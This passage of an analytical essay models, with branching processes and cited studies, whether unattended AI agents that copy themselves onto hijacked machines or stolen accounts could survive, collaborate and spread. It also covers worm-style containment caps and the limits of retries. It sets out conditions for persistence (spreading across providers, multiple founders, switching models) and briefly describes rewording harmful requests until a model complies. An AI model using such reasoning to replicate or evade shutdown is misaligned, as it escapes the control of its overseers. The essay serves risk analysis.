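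The positive result needs the mentor's behavior to be learnable. The mentor's policy must belong to a class of policies that the agent knows, and that class must have either finite Littlestone dimension or finite VC dimension. These dimensions are standard measures of how varied the policies in a class can be. If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also be "smooth", meaning that each is drawn from a distribution that isn't too concentrated compared with a uniform one. If local generalization also holds, Plaut, Zhu and Russell give an algorithm whose total regret and rate of asking both go to zero. The agent mostly follows a standard learning method and occasionally asks the mentor at random. It also asks whenever a situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

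The guarantee improves slowly. When a situation takes n numbers to describe, the bound on regret over T rounds shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on the rate of asking as T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound on asking takes 64 times as many rounds when n is 1, and over four trillion times as many when n is 10. These are worst-case bounds, and the algorithm may do much better in practice, but an agent that deals with hosting companies, clients and banks needs far more than ten numbers to describe its situation.

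That model covers only avoiding catastrophe, which an agent might manage by doing nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward. It starts with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one untried action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. No learning method can guarantee a good result there without further assumptions. The paper proves that, given a mentor, local generalization and the usual learnability conditions, an agent with no prior knowledge and no resets can bring its average shortfall against the mentor to zero while asking for help less and less often. This measure is stricter than asymptotic optimality. It compares the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same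 starting point, so falling into a trap adds to the agent's shortfall in every later round.

The known ways around Heaven or Hell fall into three groups: assuming that all errors are recoverable, giving the agent enough prior knowledge, and letting it ask for help. An unattended agent has nobody assigned to help it, though it could pay a stronger model for advice if it had the money. Backups might make some errors recoverable. Mostly the agent has to rely on prior knowledge. A language model has much more of this than the learners in these theorems, which start with none, because it was trained on many accounts of people deleting the wrong folder or falling for a scam. The theory gives no estimate of how far that training lowers r.

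### What caution costs

An agent that knows an action is dangerous can decline to take it. This is the best reply to the argument, because it means a careful agent can lower r. Cohen and colleagues describe an idealized agent that behaves this way. It can take a safe action that yields half the maximum reward, or test another that yields nothing until some unknown date, which may never come, and the maximum from then on. At the start, one test is worthwhile. If the agent tests at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never yield a reward, so it rationally stops testing for good and will never find out if it was wrong.

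Declining risky actions usually lowers p as well as r, because earning money involves opening accounts, sending payments and changing systems. Caution improves the agent's prospects only if it cuts r by a larger factor than it cuts p.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) measured something close to this trade. It tested seven models on 144 simulated office and server-administration scenarios. In 120 of them, the agent lacked information, confirmation or permission it needed and should have stopped. The other 24 were safe and explicitly permitted. With no special instructions, Llama 3.1 8B, a small downloadable model, stopped in 51% of the hazardous scenarios and completed 22 of the 24 safe ones. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped in 62% of the hazardous scenarios but completed only 7 of the safe ones.

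Telling the model to be careful could make things worse. Instructions to pause when something was missing raised GPT-4o's rate of stopping from 53% to 83%, but cut its completed safe tasks from 19 to 1. If we treat the hazardous actions that got through as a stand-in for r and the completed safe tasks as a stand-in for p, r fell to about a third of its earlier value and p to a nineteenth, so the ratio of r to p, which decides survival, rose nearly sevenfold. The effect varied a lot between models, and two Gemini models and GPT-5.4-mini improved on both measures.

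A separate program that checked each action before it ran did much better. It raised Llama's rate of stopping to 88%, while the number of safe tasks Llama completed fell only from 22 to 18. By the same rough reading, p/r improved by a factor of about 3.2. The same improvement would raise the household agent's chance of meeting fifty needs from under 1% to about 20%, if r started at 0.5%. This is only an illustration, because most of the hazardous actions in the test would not have ended an agent's run, and 24 safe scenarios is a small sample.

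An unattended agent could use only part of that program. The program asks the user for missing details and checks the conversation for the user's approval of actions that need permission. With no user, either check can leave the agent waiting indefinitely. The agent could still recheck the state of a system before acting, since that doesn't require an answer from anyone.

Waiting is also risky when time costs money or exposes the agent to discovery. Suppose a bold agent has a 5% chance of success and a 1% chance of an irreversible error on each attempt, while a cautious agent has chances of 1% and 0.1%. The cautious agent has twice the ratio of success to error, so it would be safer if nothing else could end the run. But if each attempt also carries a 0.2% chance that the hosting company closes the account for unrelated reasons, the bold agent succeeds before the run ends 81% of the time,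 and the cautious one 77%.

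## The case that a population survives while its members fail

A single agent with a constant risk of ruin will eventually make an irreversible error. A population of such agents can still last indefinitely if its members set up new copies faster than they fail.

### Counting successors

In Victorian England, the scientist Francis Galton wondered whether prominent families were dying out because comfort had made them less fertile. To see how surnames would die out by chance alone, he treated each man's number of sons as random. Mathematicians now call this model a branching process. *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (Corral and Font-Clos, 2012) uses it to explain how a rupture spreads along an earthquake fault.

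In a branching process, each member independently leaves a random number of successors, drawn from the same probability distribution. The average number of successors per member is the reproduction number, m. One founder has m^t descendants in generation t on average, so the average population shrinks when m is below 1 and grows when m is above 1.

A particular line can die out even when the average grows. Let q be the chance that one founder's line eventually dies out, and let a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on be the chances that a member leaves no successors, one, two and so on. If the founder leaves none, the line ends. If it leaves one, the line dies out only if that successor's line does, which has chance q. If it leaves two, both of their lines have to die out, which has chance q². So q = f(q), where f(q) = a₀ + a₁q + a₂q² + …, and the extinction probability is the smallest root of this equation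 between 0 and 1.

The value 1 is always a root. Henry Watson, the mathematician who took up Galton's problem, wrongly concluded from this that every family must die out. When m is above 1, there is a smaller root, and the line has some chance of lasting forever. When m is 1 or less, extinction is certain unless every member leaves exactly one successor. This includes m = 1, where the average size never changes, because the actual size drifts up and down at random and stays at zero once it gets there.

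### Copies that come and go

Suppose each running copy sets up another at rate b and fails permanently at rate d. Let q be the probability that a single founder's line eventually dies out. The founder either sets up a new copy before failing, with probability b/(b + d), or fails first, with probability d/(b + d). If it sets up a copy, there are two lines, and both must die out. So q = d/(b + d) + q² × b/(b + d), which has the roots 1 and d/b.

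If the birth rate b is twice the death rate d, one founder's line has a 1/2 chance of dying out. The chance that ten founders' lines all die out is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%. If b is below d, every line dies out, however many founders there are.

This is the gambler's ruin calculation again, with copies in place of money. The risk of extinction is also concentrated at the start. When b is twice d, a third of founders fail before making a copy, and those failures account for two-thirds of all extinctions.

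A population's survival depends on the same ratio as a single agent's. The reproduction number, m, is the average number of attempts a copy makes before it fails for good, times the average number of new copies it gains per attempt. If each attempt to set up a copy succeeds with probability p and ruins the agent making the attempt with probability r, a copy makes 1/r attempts on average, so m = p/r. For a single agent, p/r was the average number of needs it met before ruin. For a population to have a chance of lasting indefinitely, p/r must exceed 1, and even then the line descended from one founder dies out with probability r/p.

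| Chance of ruin per attempt (p = 5%) | Reproduction number | One founder's line dies out | Ten founders' lines all die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | 5 | 20% | 1 in 10 million |
| 2.5% | 2 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 4% | 1.25 | 80% | 11% |
| 5% | 1 | 100% | 100% |

In the top row, a lone household agent has less than a 1% chance of meeting fifty needs in a row, but the line of copies it starts has a 90% chance of lasting forever. The 90% figure is too high because it assumes that every success produces a copy, when each copy must also use some successes to pay for its machine and replace expired logins. If nine in ten successes go to upkeep, m falls from 10 to 1 and the line is certain to die out.

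### The same average, different odds

Two populations with the same m can have very different chances of extinction. *Extinction in a branching process* (Sawaya and Klaere, 2013) compares cases in which each member leaves 2 successors on average and never more than 20. If a member gets 20 tries, each with a 10% chance of success, one founder's line dies out 18% of the time. The figure is 50% if the number of successors follows a truncated geometric distribution, which is close to the case of constant rates b and d. It is 92% if a member has a 10% chance of leaving 20 successors and otherwise leaves none.

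Sawaya and Klaere call that last case the "long shot" and show that it has the highest extinction risk possible for that average and that maximum. It also best fits the slogan about members failing, since nine in ten leave no offspring. An agent would be in this position if it usually failed to copy itself but occasionally gained access to a cloud account with room for many copies. A high average does little to reduce this risk. If each copy had a 1% chance of setting up 1,000 others, m would be 10, but one founder's line would still die out 99% of the time.

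A population with more founders is less likely to die out. Ten long-shot lines all die out about 43% of the time, and fifty only 1.4% of the time. *Cell Population Growth Kinetics in the Presence of Stochastic Heterogeneity* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect in leukemia cells. Of 240 cultures, 80 started from one cell each, 80 from four and 80 from ten. Fourteen of the one-cell cultures died out, and all the others grew. At that rate, a four-cell culture would die out about once in a thousand tries if the cells were independent, so the result matches the formula's prediction.

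Founders matter most when m is only slightly above 1. Corral and Font-Clos show that the survival chance of one founder's line is then roughly 2(m − 1) divided by the variance in the number of successors. With constant rates and m at 1.1, the survival chance is about 9%.

### When copies work together

In a branching process, copies neither help nor hinder each other. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) asked in *Ecology of AI Agents* what would change if the copies worked together to break into computers and make room for more copies.

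Crawley and Tanaka count a population in units, which are active AI systems that can help add further units. Copying weights or restarting a machine adds a unit only if it results in another such system. A controller and its subagents count as one unit. A new unit might use a stolen key to a model provider, run a downloadable model on a hijacked computer, or be someone else's agent that the population has recruited.

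The first case has no collaboration. Every interval, each of N units makes its own attempt, which succeeds with probability q. (This q is a success rate, not the extinction probability above.) A success adds κ units on average, and a fraction μ of existing units disappears. The population therefore changes by N(κq − μ) per interval, and it grows only if q is above μ/κ. A unit lasts 1/μ intervals on average and adds κq units in each, so m = κq/μ and the threshold is again m = 1. Population size makes no difference, because a thousand units shrink by the same percentage as ten.

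Units that collaborate make one joint attempt per interval, and its chance of success, p(N), rises with the number of units, N. Crawley and Tanaka model the attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions. Each extra level of depth multiplies the work but resolves only a fixed share of the remaining failures. If the units divide the search perfectly, p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β), where p₀ is the success rate of a group of known size N₀ and β measures the gain from collaboration.

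In the worked case, 16 units succeed 10% of the time, the threshold μ/κ is 20%, and β is 0.035. Doubling the population removes only about 2.4% of the remaining failures, but the success rate still reaches 20% at 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035) units, or about 463. A population of 16 shrinks and one above 463 grows, even though the individual units are no more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after the zoologist W. C. Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

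Crawley and Tanaka conclude that tests on small groups can't show that large ones are safe. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but has published results on cybersecurity-related tasks only for groups of up to 16.

Crawley and Tanaka describe their work as a toy theory, and the figure of 463 shouldn't be taken as an estimate for real agents. The figure is very sensitive to β. When they fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents writing exploits for known software flaws, they got values of β between 0.025 and 0.069. Across that range, the threshold in the worked case falls from about 1,800 units to about 90. Each fit also relies on just three data points, and writing an exploit is only part of setting up a new agent.

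The threshold also depends on the form of collaboration. If the useful work grows more slowly than the number of units, as N^0.72, the threshold rises to 1,714. If a shared bottleneck limits the useful work, the threshold is about 550, but no population grows if β is below 0.026. If coordination costs eventually reduce the total work done, only populations between 761 and 2,610 grow, and none would grow if β fell from 0.035 to 0.033.

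Crawley and Tanaka also assume that κ stays constant, so machines and logins never run short; that the mix of units stays the same; and that a large population loses the same fraction of its units as a small one. The last assumption is the hardest to accept, since hundreds of agents breaking into computers would surely attract more attention than sixteen. If the larger population lost units at one and a half times the rate, the threshold would be about 21,000.

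The theory covers only average growth, so it doesn't model chance extinction. In it, any population above the threshold grows, whereas in a branching process with m = 2, a single founder's line may well die out. Large numbers help in the theory because collaborating units become better at the task, but they help in the branching process only because having more independent founders makes it less likely that every line fails.

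### When copies fail together

The 0.1% figure for ten founders assumes that their lines fail independently. Copies of a text-file agent may share a provider account, a route for receiving money, or a flaw in their instructions. If the provider closes the shared account, all the copies stop at once.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each month of an event that stops every copy. The population can't last forever, whatever its m and however many copies it has, and its chance of surviving five years is at most 55%. If the copies were split between two providers with independent monthly risks of 1%, and could replace a lost half within the month, the monthly risk of losing everything would fall to 1 in 10,000.

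Shared bad luck can wipe out the population even if no single event stops every copy. Suppose m is 3 in good months and 0.3 in bad ones, and the two are equally common. Although the average m is 1.65, which is above 1, a good month and a bad month together multiply the population by 3 × 0.3, or 0.9, so it shrinks by 10% every two months and eventually dies out.

*Survival in locally and globally changing environments* (Schinazi, 2016) shows that when all members share each good or bad period, a population can survive only if the average of ln(m) is above zero, which is a stricter condition than an average m above 1. In one example, m is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum. If everyone shares the draw, survival is possible only if the maximum is above 2.72, which puts the average above 1.36. If m is fixed at the average, the average has to exceed 1. If conditions differ between members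 and new members usually inherit their parent's, an average just above 0.5 can be enough, because a few lines in good conditions keep the population going.

This rule also affects Crawley and Tanaka's threshold, because their collaborating units succeed or fail as a group. Suppose a success adds one unit for each existing unit, and a fifth of the units disappear in every interval. At 463 units, the population shrinks by 20% in four intervals out of five and grows by 80% in the other. Average growth is zero, but a typical run of five intervals leaves only 74% of the units. The average logarithm of the growth factor turns positive at a success rate of 27.5%, which the formula reaches at about 7,800 units. Smaller gains and losses would bring the thresholds of 463 and 7,800 closer together.

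A population's size is poor protection against losses that hit all its members at once. *Branching processes in random environment which extinct at a given moment* (2010) describes how a population at the border between growth and decline can become very large and then disappear in one catastrophic period.

The obvious remedy for shared loss is to spread out. *Colonization and Collapse* (2015) models populations in which a site loses all its members at once, and finds that living at many sites helps survival. According to *Extinction time in growth models subject to geometric catastrophes* (2021), however, spreading out may or may not prolong a population's life. Several colonies have several chances to survive, but a catastrophe more easily wipes out a small colony, and colonists may die competing for space. An agent population would face a similar tradeoff, since giving each group of copies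 its own provider and payment route protects against shared loss but makes every new copy harder to set up.

### Crowding and inherited faults

A branching process with m above 1 either dies out or grows without limit, but a real population can't grow forever. Suppose m is 2 when every suitable machine is free. Once copies occupy half the machines, an attempt finds a free one half as often, m falls to 1, and growth stops. A population limited in this way will eventually die out, because there is always some chance that every copy fails before any is replaced. If failures are independent, though, extinction can take an extremely long time. With ten copies, each with a 10% chance of failing in a given month, the chance that all of them fail in the same month is 1 in 10 billion.

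Copies can also inherit faults. If a fifth of new copies cannot set up others, an m of 1.25 falls to 1, and a population that might have survived is certain to die out. Less serious faults can persist for a long time. Wang and colleagues started new cultures in fresh medium, each with about 78 cells from a fast-growing or slow-growing culture. Most of the fast group filled half their wells in about 11 days, while most of the slow group took 16 to 20. The difference had lasted for at least 15 generations.

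Inheritance can also help a population. In the cultures with ten founders, at least one founder almost always grew fast, and its descendants soon dominated. Similarly, when an agent that can't copy itself fails, its fault disappears with it. A fault that doesn't stop an agent from copying itself is more dangerous to the population, particularly if agents share tools or notes. *EVOMAL* (2026) defines a reproduction number for corrupted skills that coding agents write into a shared library, where other agents can pick them up.

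A population may persist for reasons largely unrelated to its own copying. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) shows that a steady supply of new arrivals can maintain a population whose lines all die out, and that two lines that would each shrink alone can grow together. If people launched 100 new agents per generation and m was 0.9, the population would level off at about 1,000, but it would disappear if the launches stopped.

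### The precedent of computer worms

Computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, show that a population can grow large even when almost every attempt to spread fails. In July 2001, the second version of the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. Each infected machine tried internet addresses at random. Only about 360,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so each attempt had about a 1 in 12,000 chance of success.

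In *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005) treated the early spread of a worm as a branching process. They argued that models of average growth are unreliable at this stage, when few machines are infected and chance matters a great deal. If each infected machine can make at most M attempts, each with success probability p, it infects m = Mp others on average. The worm is certain to die out if and only if M is 1/p or less. That limit is 11,930 attempts for Code Red and 35,791 for SQL Slammer, which had fewer vulnerable targets.

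Sellke and colleagues used a rate of six attempts a second in a simulation. At that rate, a machine infected with Code Red would reach its limit in 33 minutes. If left alone for a day, it would make over half a million attempts, which gives an m of about 43 while vulnerable machines are plentiful.

Sellke and colleagues proposed a cap on the number of different addresses each machine could contact over several weeks. A machine that reached the cap would go offline until someone had checked it. With a cap of 10,000 and ten machines infected at the start, Code Red would infect fewer than 360 machines with 99% probability, and about 60 on average. A thousand simulated outbreaks closely matched the formula behind these figures. Because the cap applies to total attempts, a worm can't escape it by working slowly.

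The cap would hardly have affected ordinary users. Sellke and colleagues looked at 30 days of traffic from 1,645 machines at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and found that 97% had contacted fewer than 100 different addresses, while the busiest had contacted about 4,000. *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms* presents methods with much tighter limits, which could stop a scanning machine after fewer than 10 attempts with very few false alarms.

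The same rule would apply to agents, but the cap would have to be lower. An agent that succeeds in 5% of its attempts to set up a copy would need a cap of 20 attempts, not 12,000, and those attempts might look like ordinary sign-ups and purchases instead of thousands of identical probes. Even a very strict cap would fail against a capable enough agent. If each copy could make only two attempts but each attempt had a 60% chance of success, m would be 1.2, and one founder's line would have a 56% chance of lasting.

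## Whether each retry is a fresh chance

The retry formula assumes that every attempt at a task has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Suppose instead that an agent succeeds half the time on a fifth of its tasks and never on the rest. Its average success rate is 10%, so the formula predicts that it will solve about 65% of its tasks within ten attempts each. It would actually solve about 20%, because ten attempts are enough for nearly all of the tasks it can do and don't help with the others. Even a thousand attempts per task would not raise the total above 20%.

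The same problem could lie behind the household agent's 5% success rate. If the agent has a 5% chance on every task, 100 attempts are almost always enough. If it has a 50% chance on one task in ten and no chance on the rest, 100 attempts solve only 10% of tasks.

When an agent's ability is that uneven, each failure is a sign that it can't do the task at all. The household agent's first attempt at a new task would have a 5% chance of success, but that chance would fall to 2.6% after one failure and 0.17% after five.

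An agent that can choose its work can avoid this by dropping a freelance job after one failure and taking an unrelated one. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of success again, and the retry formula holds. But some necessary tasks have no easier substitute, such as restarting the agent's own scaffolding or recovering a particular login.

### How success grows with more attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and its average over many tasks is called coverage. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage by letting language models make up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. For SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, each attempt was a complete agent run, and the limit was 250 attempts per issue. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a freely downloadable model, solved 15.9% of the issues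 with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

That result supports retries with cheap models. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model cost under 4 cents per issue and solved 29.6% of them, while one attempt with GPT-4o cost 13 cents and solved 24%. But the retry formula predicts that the DeepSeek model would solve 58% of issues in five attempts, which is slightly more than it solved in 250 attempts.

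Weaker models fell further short of the formula's predictions. Gemma-2B, a very small Google model, solved 0.02% of programming-contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, where the formula predicts 86%. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of those problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because they had seen less code in training.

Brown and colleagues found that coverage c after k attempts often follows a power law, log c ≈ ak^b, where a and b are negative and depend on the model and the tasks. Fitting this curve to the SWE-bench results for one attempt and for 250 gives a b of about −0.21. The curve gives 27% coverage after five attempts, close to the actual 29.6%. If it continued to hold beyond 250 attempts, reaching 90% coverage would take nearly 900,000.

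The power law was puzzling because the retry formula implies that the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked 128 math problems and found that each one followed the exponential rule. The power law came from averaging over problems, a few of which were so hard that they stayed unsolved after many attempts.

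Suppose the success rate p varies across tasks and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average is 50%, so the formula predicts that ten attempts will all fail on about one task in a thousand. But averaging (1 − p)^10 over the tasks gives 1/11, so all ten fail on about 9% of tasks. After k attempts, the share of unsolved tasks is 1/(k + 1), which is a power law even though each task follows the exponential rule. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law with exponent −b appears when the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1) and, under mild conditions, only then. With b at 0.21, the density rises steeply as p approaches zero, so a large share of tasks are close to impossible.

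Another group repeatedly reworded harmful requests until a model agreed to answer. For most models, the remaining refusals fell as a power law with the number of attempts. Llama 3 8B was an exception and answered every request within the allowed number of attempts. Because it had no tail of nearly impossible cases, its remaining refusals disappeared faster than any power law.

### Tasks that more attempts don't solve

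Newer models solve far more tasks with one attempt, but additional attempts stop yielding new solutions sooner. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues tested OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026). The model solved 67.0% of the tasks with one attempt. At least one attempt was correct on 79.0% of tasks when it had eight attempts, and on 79.2% when it had sixteen.

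Sunkaraneni and colleagues split the chance that k attempts all fail into two parts, B + R(k). B, which they call the blind-spot floor, is the share of tasks on which the model has no chance. R(k) covers tasks the model can solve but happened to fail on all k attempts, and it shrinks to zero as k grows. Repeated attempts therefore come with a guarantee only if the model has at least some minimum chance, α, on every task. The retry formula with α in place of p then gives the worst case.

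A finite test can't distinguish a success rate of zero from a very small one, so the 20.8% of tasks still unsolved is only an upper limit on B. But the curve is nearly flat after eight attempts, which suggests that the remaining tasks had low success rates. If each had had a 10% success rate, eight more attempts would have solved 57% of them, rather than about 1%.

Qwen3.6-27B, the model that NVIDIA suggests for a home computer, did about as well. At least one of its attempts was correct on 79.2% of the same tasks, and the published figures imply that a single attempt succeeded about 63% of the time. That single-attempt rate is much higher than the household agent's 5%, though fixing a bug in existing code is a different task from finding a client.

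*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) reports a similar shortfall for two software agents, OpenHands and USEagent, that started afresh on each attempt. The table compares the formula with the results of independent attempts.

| Agent or model | Attempts | Solved with one | Formula's prediction | Actually solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5 | 15.9% | 58% | 29.6% |
| OpenHands | 5 | 26.8% | 79% | 44.1% |
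| USEagent | 5 | 33.2% | 87% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | 67.0% | 99.99% | 79.0% |

In every row, retries helped, but the formula predicted far more success than occurred. These figures also count a task as solved if any attempt was correct, even if the agent could not have picked out the correct one.

A different model may not have the same blind spots. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k describes only the current model and doesn't limit what further training could achieve. If its owner or setup allows it, an agent could download a newer model and try the same task again. It could also alternate between several models. If at least one of them has a chance α of succeeding at the task, that model still gets its share of the attempts, which is 50 out of 100 when there are two models.

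Retrying with a different model helps only if the models fail on different tasks. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested pairs of agents across 18,000 missions, with one agent handing its work to the other. When both ran on the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, both failed in 90% of the missions in which at least one did. If the two fail equally often, then when one fails, the other also fails about 95% of the time. The handoff may explain some of this, since the second agent has to work with what the first one produced. But replacing one agent's model with a different one significantly weakened the link, which suggests that the shared model was part of the cause. Choosing a replacement from another company brought no further gain.

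Copies of an agent can also fail for the same reason. Ten founders are no safer than one if they all run on a model that can't get past a hosting company's sign-up page.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent looking for its first client needs one success, so the right measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent that deletes old files every night needs to get it right every time, which makes pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, more relevant. Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on both measures.

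| Agent | One attempt | At least one of ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds half the time on every task | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, never on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Succeeds 10% of the time on every task | 10% | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Succeeds half the time on a fifth of tasks, never on the rest | 10% | 20% | 0.02% |

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that this pattern is general. When attempts share a condition, such as the difficulty of the task or the wording of the prompt, pass@k can only be lower than the formula for independent attempts predicts, and pass^k can only be higher. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) cite GPT-4o's results on a set of customer-service tasks. It succeeded 61% of the time, and it succeeded on all eight attempts at the same task 25% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the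 second figure would have been only 2%.

Inconsistency helps an agent that needs only one success. Another attempt may work if the agent sometimes succeeds at the task, but it only costs money if the agent fails the same way every time.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how consistent agents are by running 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The tasks were 165 general-assistant questions that required web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service requests that remained after 24 of the original 50 were found to contain errors. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words where the model allowed it.

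The consistency score for each task was (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 when all runs have the same outcome and 0 when half of them succeed. Average scores were low for all the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so agents that could solve a task often failed on the next run. Overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years of new models.

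Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task. But a model that fails a task five times out of five also gets a perfect consistency score for it. Some of the small models' consistency may therefore come from tasks they fail every time, where retries are useless.

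Many models in the study were also sensitive to how instructions were phrased, even when the meaning stayed the same. An agent might therefore have an easy way to make its retries differ, by rewording its own instructions after a failure, but the researchers did not test this.

#### Longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues tested how repeated attempts fare as tasks get longer. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, which would take a human from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten downloadable models attempted each task three times in each of two kinds of scaffolding, producing 23,392 completed runs. With the simpler scaffolding, average success was 76.3% on the shortest tasks, 59.8% and 50.5% on the next two length groups, and 52.1% on the longest.

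Results varied widely around the averages. DeepSeek V3 fell only from 93% to 80%, while Mistral Nemo, with 12 billion parameters, fell from 54% to 8%. The type of work mattered as much as its length. On a scale that gives credit for partly finished work, scores for software tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44, but scores for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document jobs that take a person most of an hour need only four to eight actions from an agent.

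Khanal and colleagues argue that strong models fail inconsistently on long tasks, while weak models fail uniformly. They divide the variance in success rates on the two groups of longer tasks by the variance on the two groups of shorter tasks. The ratio is 2.49 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.26 for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model.

The ratio is poor evidence for that claim. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with average p is p(1 − p), so the models' average success rates alone give ratios of about 2.2 and 0.3. An agent that always solves the same 80% of long tasks and never the rest would get nearly the same ratio as one with an 80% chance of solving each long task, but retries would help only the second agent.

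Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 4.9% of its attempts at the longer tasks, almost exactly the household agent's rate. Three attempts per task are too few to tell whether those successes were spread widely enough for the model to have solved most of the tasks in 100 attempts at each.

### What agents do after an error

All of this concerns separate attempts. Within a single run, the model reads its earlier failures before choosing its next action, which can make it more likely to repeat them.

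*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured how a failed call to a software tool changes the chance that a model will write the same call again. It tested six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each test stopped an agent just before a call that was going to fail, such as one with a missing argument, and measured how likely the model was to write that call. It then measured this again with the failed call and its error message in the prompt. Among four possible actions, the probability of the failed call rose from 6% to 54%.

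Copying the failed call caused most of the effect. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one that reported neither success nor failure, 83% of the effect remained. Adding an instruction not to repeat the call did not help. Replacing the exact text of the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

Larger models have a milder form of the problem. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that models often repeated wrong answers that were already in the conversation, and did so more as the wrong answers accumulated. Being good at the task did little to prevent this. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave models a history in which an agent had already been repeating itself. The next action ignored or contradicted that history in 21% to 59% of cases, depending on the model. The model that judged these actions agreed with human judges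 only about three-quarters of the time, and the tested models are now old.

Errors in a model's history can cause it to make more errors, and reasoning before acting may be the best remedy. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes earlier work on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, in which this effect appeared at every size but vanished when the models reasoned first.

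#### When to repeat, change or stop

An agent should repeat a failed call if the server was briefly overloaded, correct the call if an argument was wrong, and stop if it lacks permission. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested whether 13 downloadable models with 3 to 70 billion parameters could tell these cases apart.

In the first experiment, five of six models retried too rarely. When the error message appeared in its usual place, as the tool's output, they retried after at most 37% of temporary errors. When the failed call was removed and the message appeared as a note in the user's part of the conversation, the same five almost always took the right action after temporary and correctable errors. Both versions contained the same information, so at least some of these models' failures to recover came from how the scaffolding presented the error.

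The other model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the opposite problem and kept calling the tool after errors that no retry could fix, with the failed call gone and the note in place. Adding "Do not call any tool again" did not stop it in any of 60 cases. Putting the note in a new message after the failed call stopped it in 59 of 60.

Woo and colleagues then built a version that kept the failed call and added a new message after it with advice to retry, correct or stop. On a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, it raised success after visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. Qwen3-8B's success after temporary faults rose from 3% to 43%. A second benchmark showed no benefit. The software had to infer the type of error from its wording, and on the first benchmark its advice was right for only 30% of visible errors.

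In a small test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. Without the new messages, Qwen3-8B made an average of 7.7 requests across six tasks and invented a result in a third of its runs, while Qwen3-32B averaged 3.8 requests and invented a result in half. With them, both models made one request, invented nothing and reported the problem every time. For an unattended agent, the main benefit of stopping early would be moving on to another task.

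### Starting again or carrying on

If earlier failures in the prompt make later ones more likely, an agent might do better to clear its prompt and start again. Yang models this effect by giving the first attempt a success rate p₀ and every later attempt in the same context a lower rate p₁. The chance of success within K attempts is then 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K − 1). If the household agent's success rate fell from 5% to 1% after its first failure, it would have a 65% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, compared with 99.4% if every attempt started fresh.

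Yang's evidence that this happens in practice is weak. It comes from a software company, Verdent, whose agent solved 76.1% of tasks with one attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. Independent attempts would have reached 98.6%. Setting p₁ to 11.3% reproduces the result exactly, but an adjustable number can always be set to match a single result. Hard tasks could equally explain the shortfall, since the agents in Yang's data that did start afresh fell even further below the rate predicted for independent attempts.

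More direct evidence comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which found that a model made fewer errors when its prompt contained only its most recent turns. Asking models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. The shorter prompt worked because the task didn't depend on earlier turns, but real work often does.

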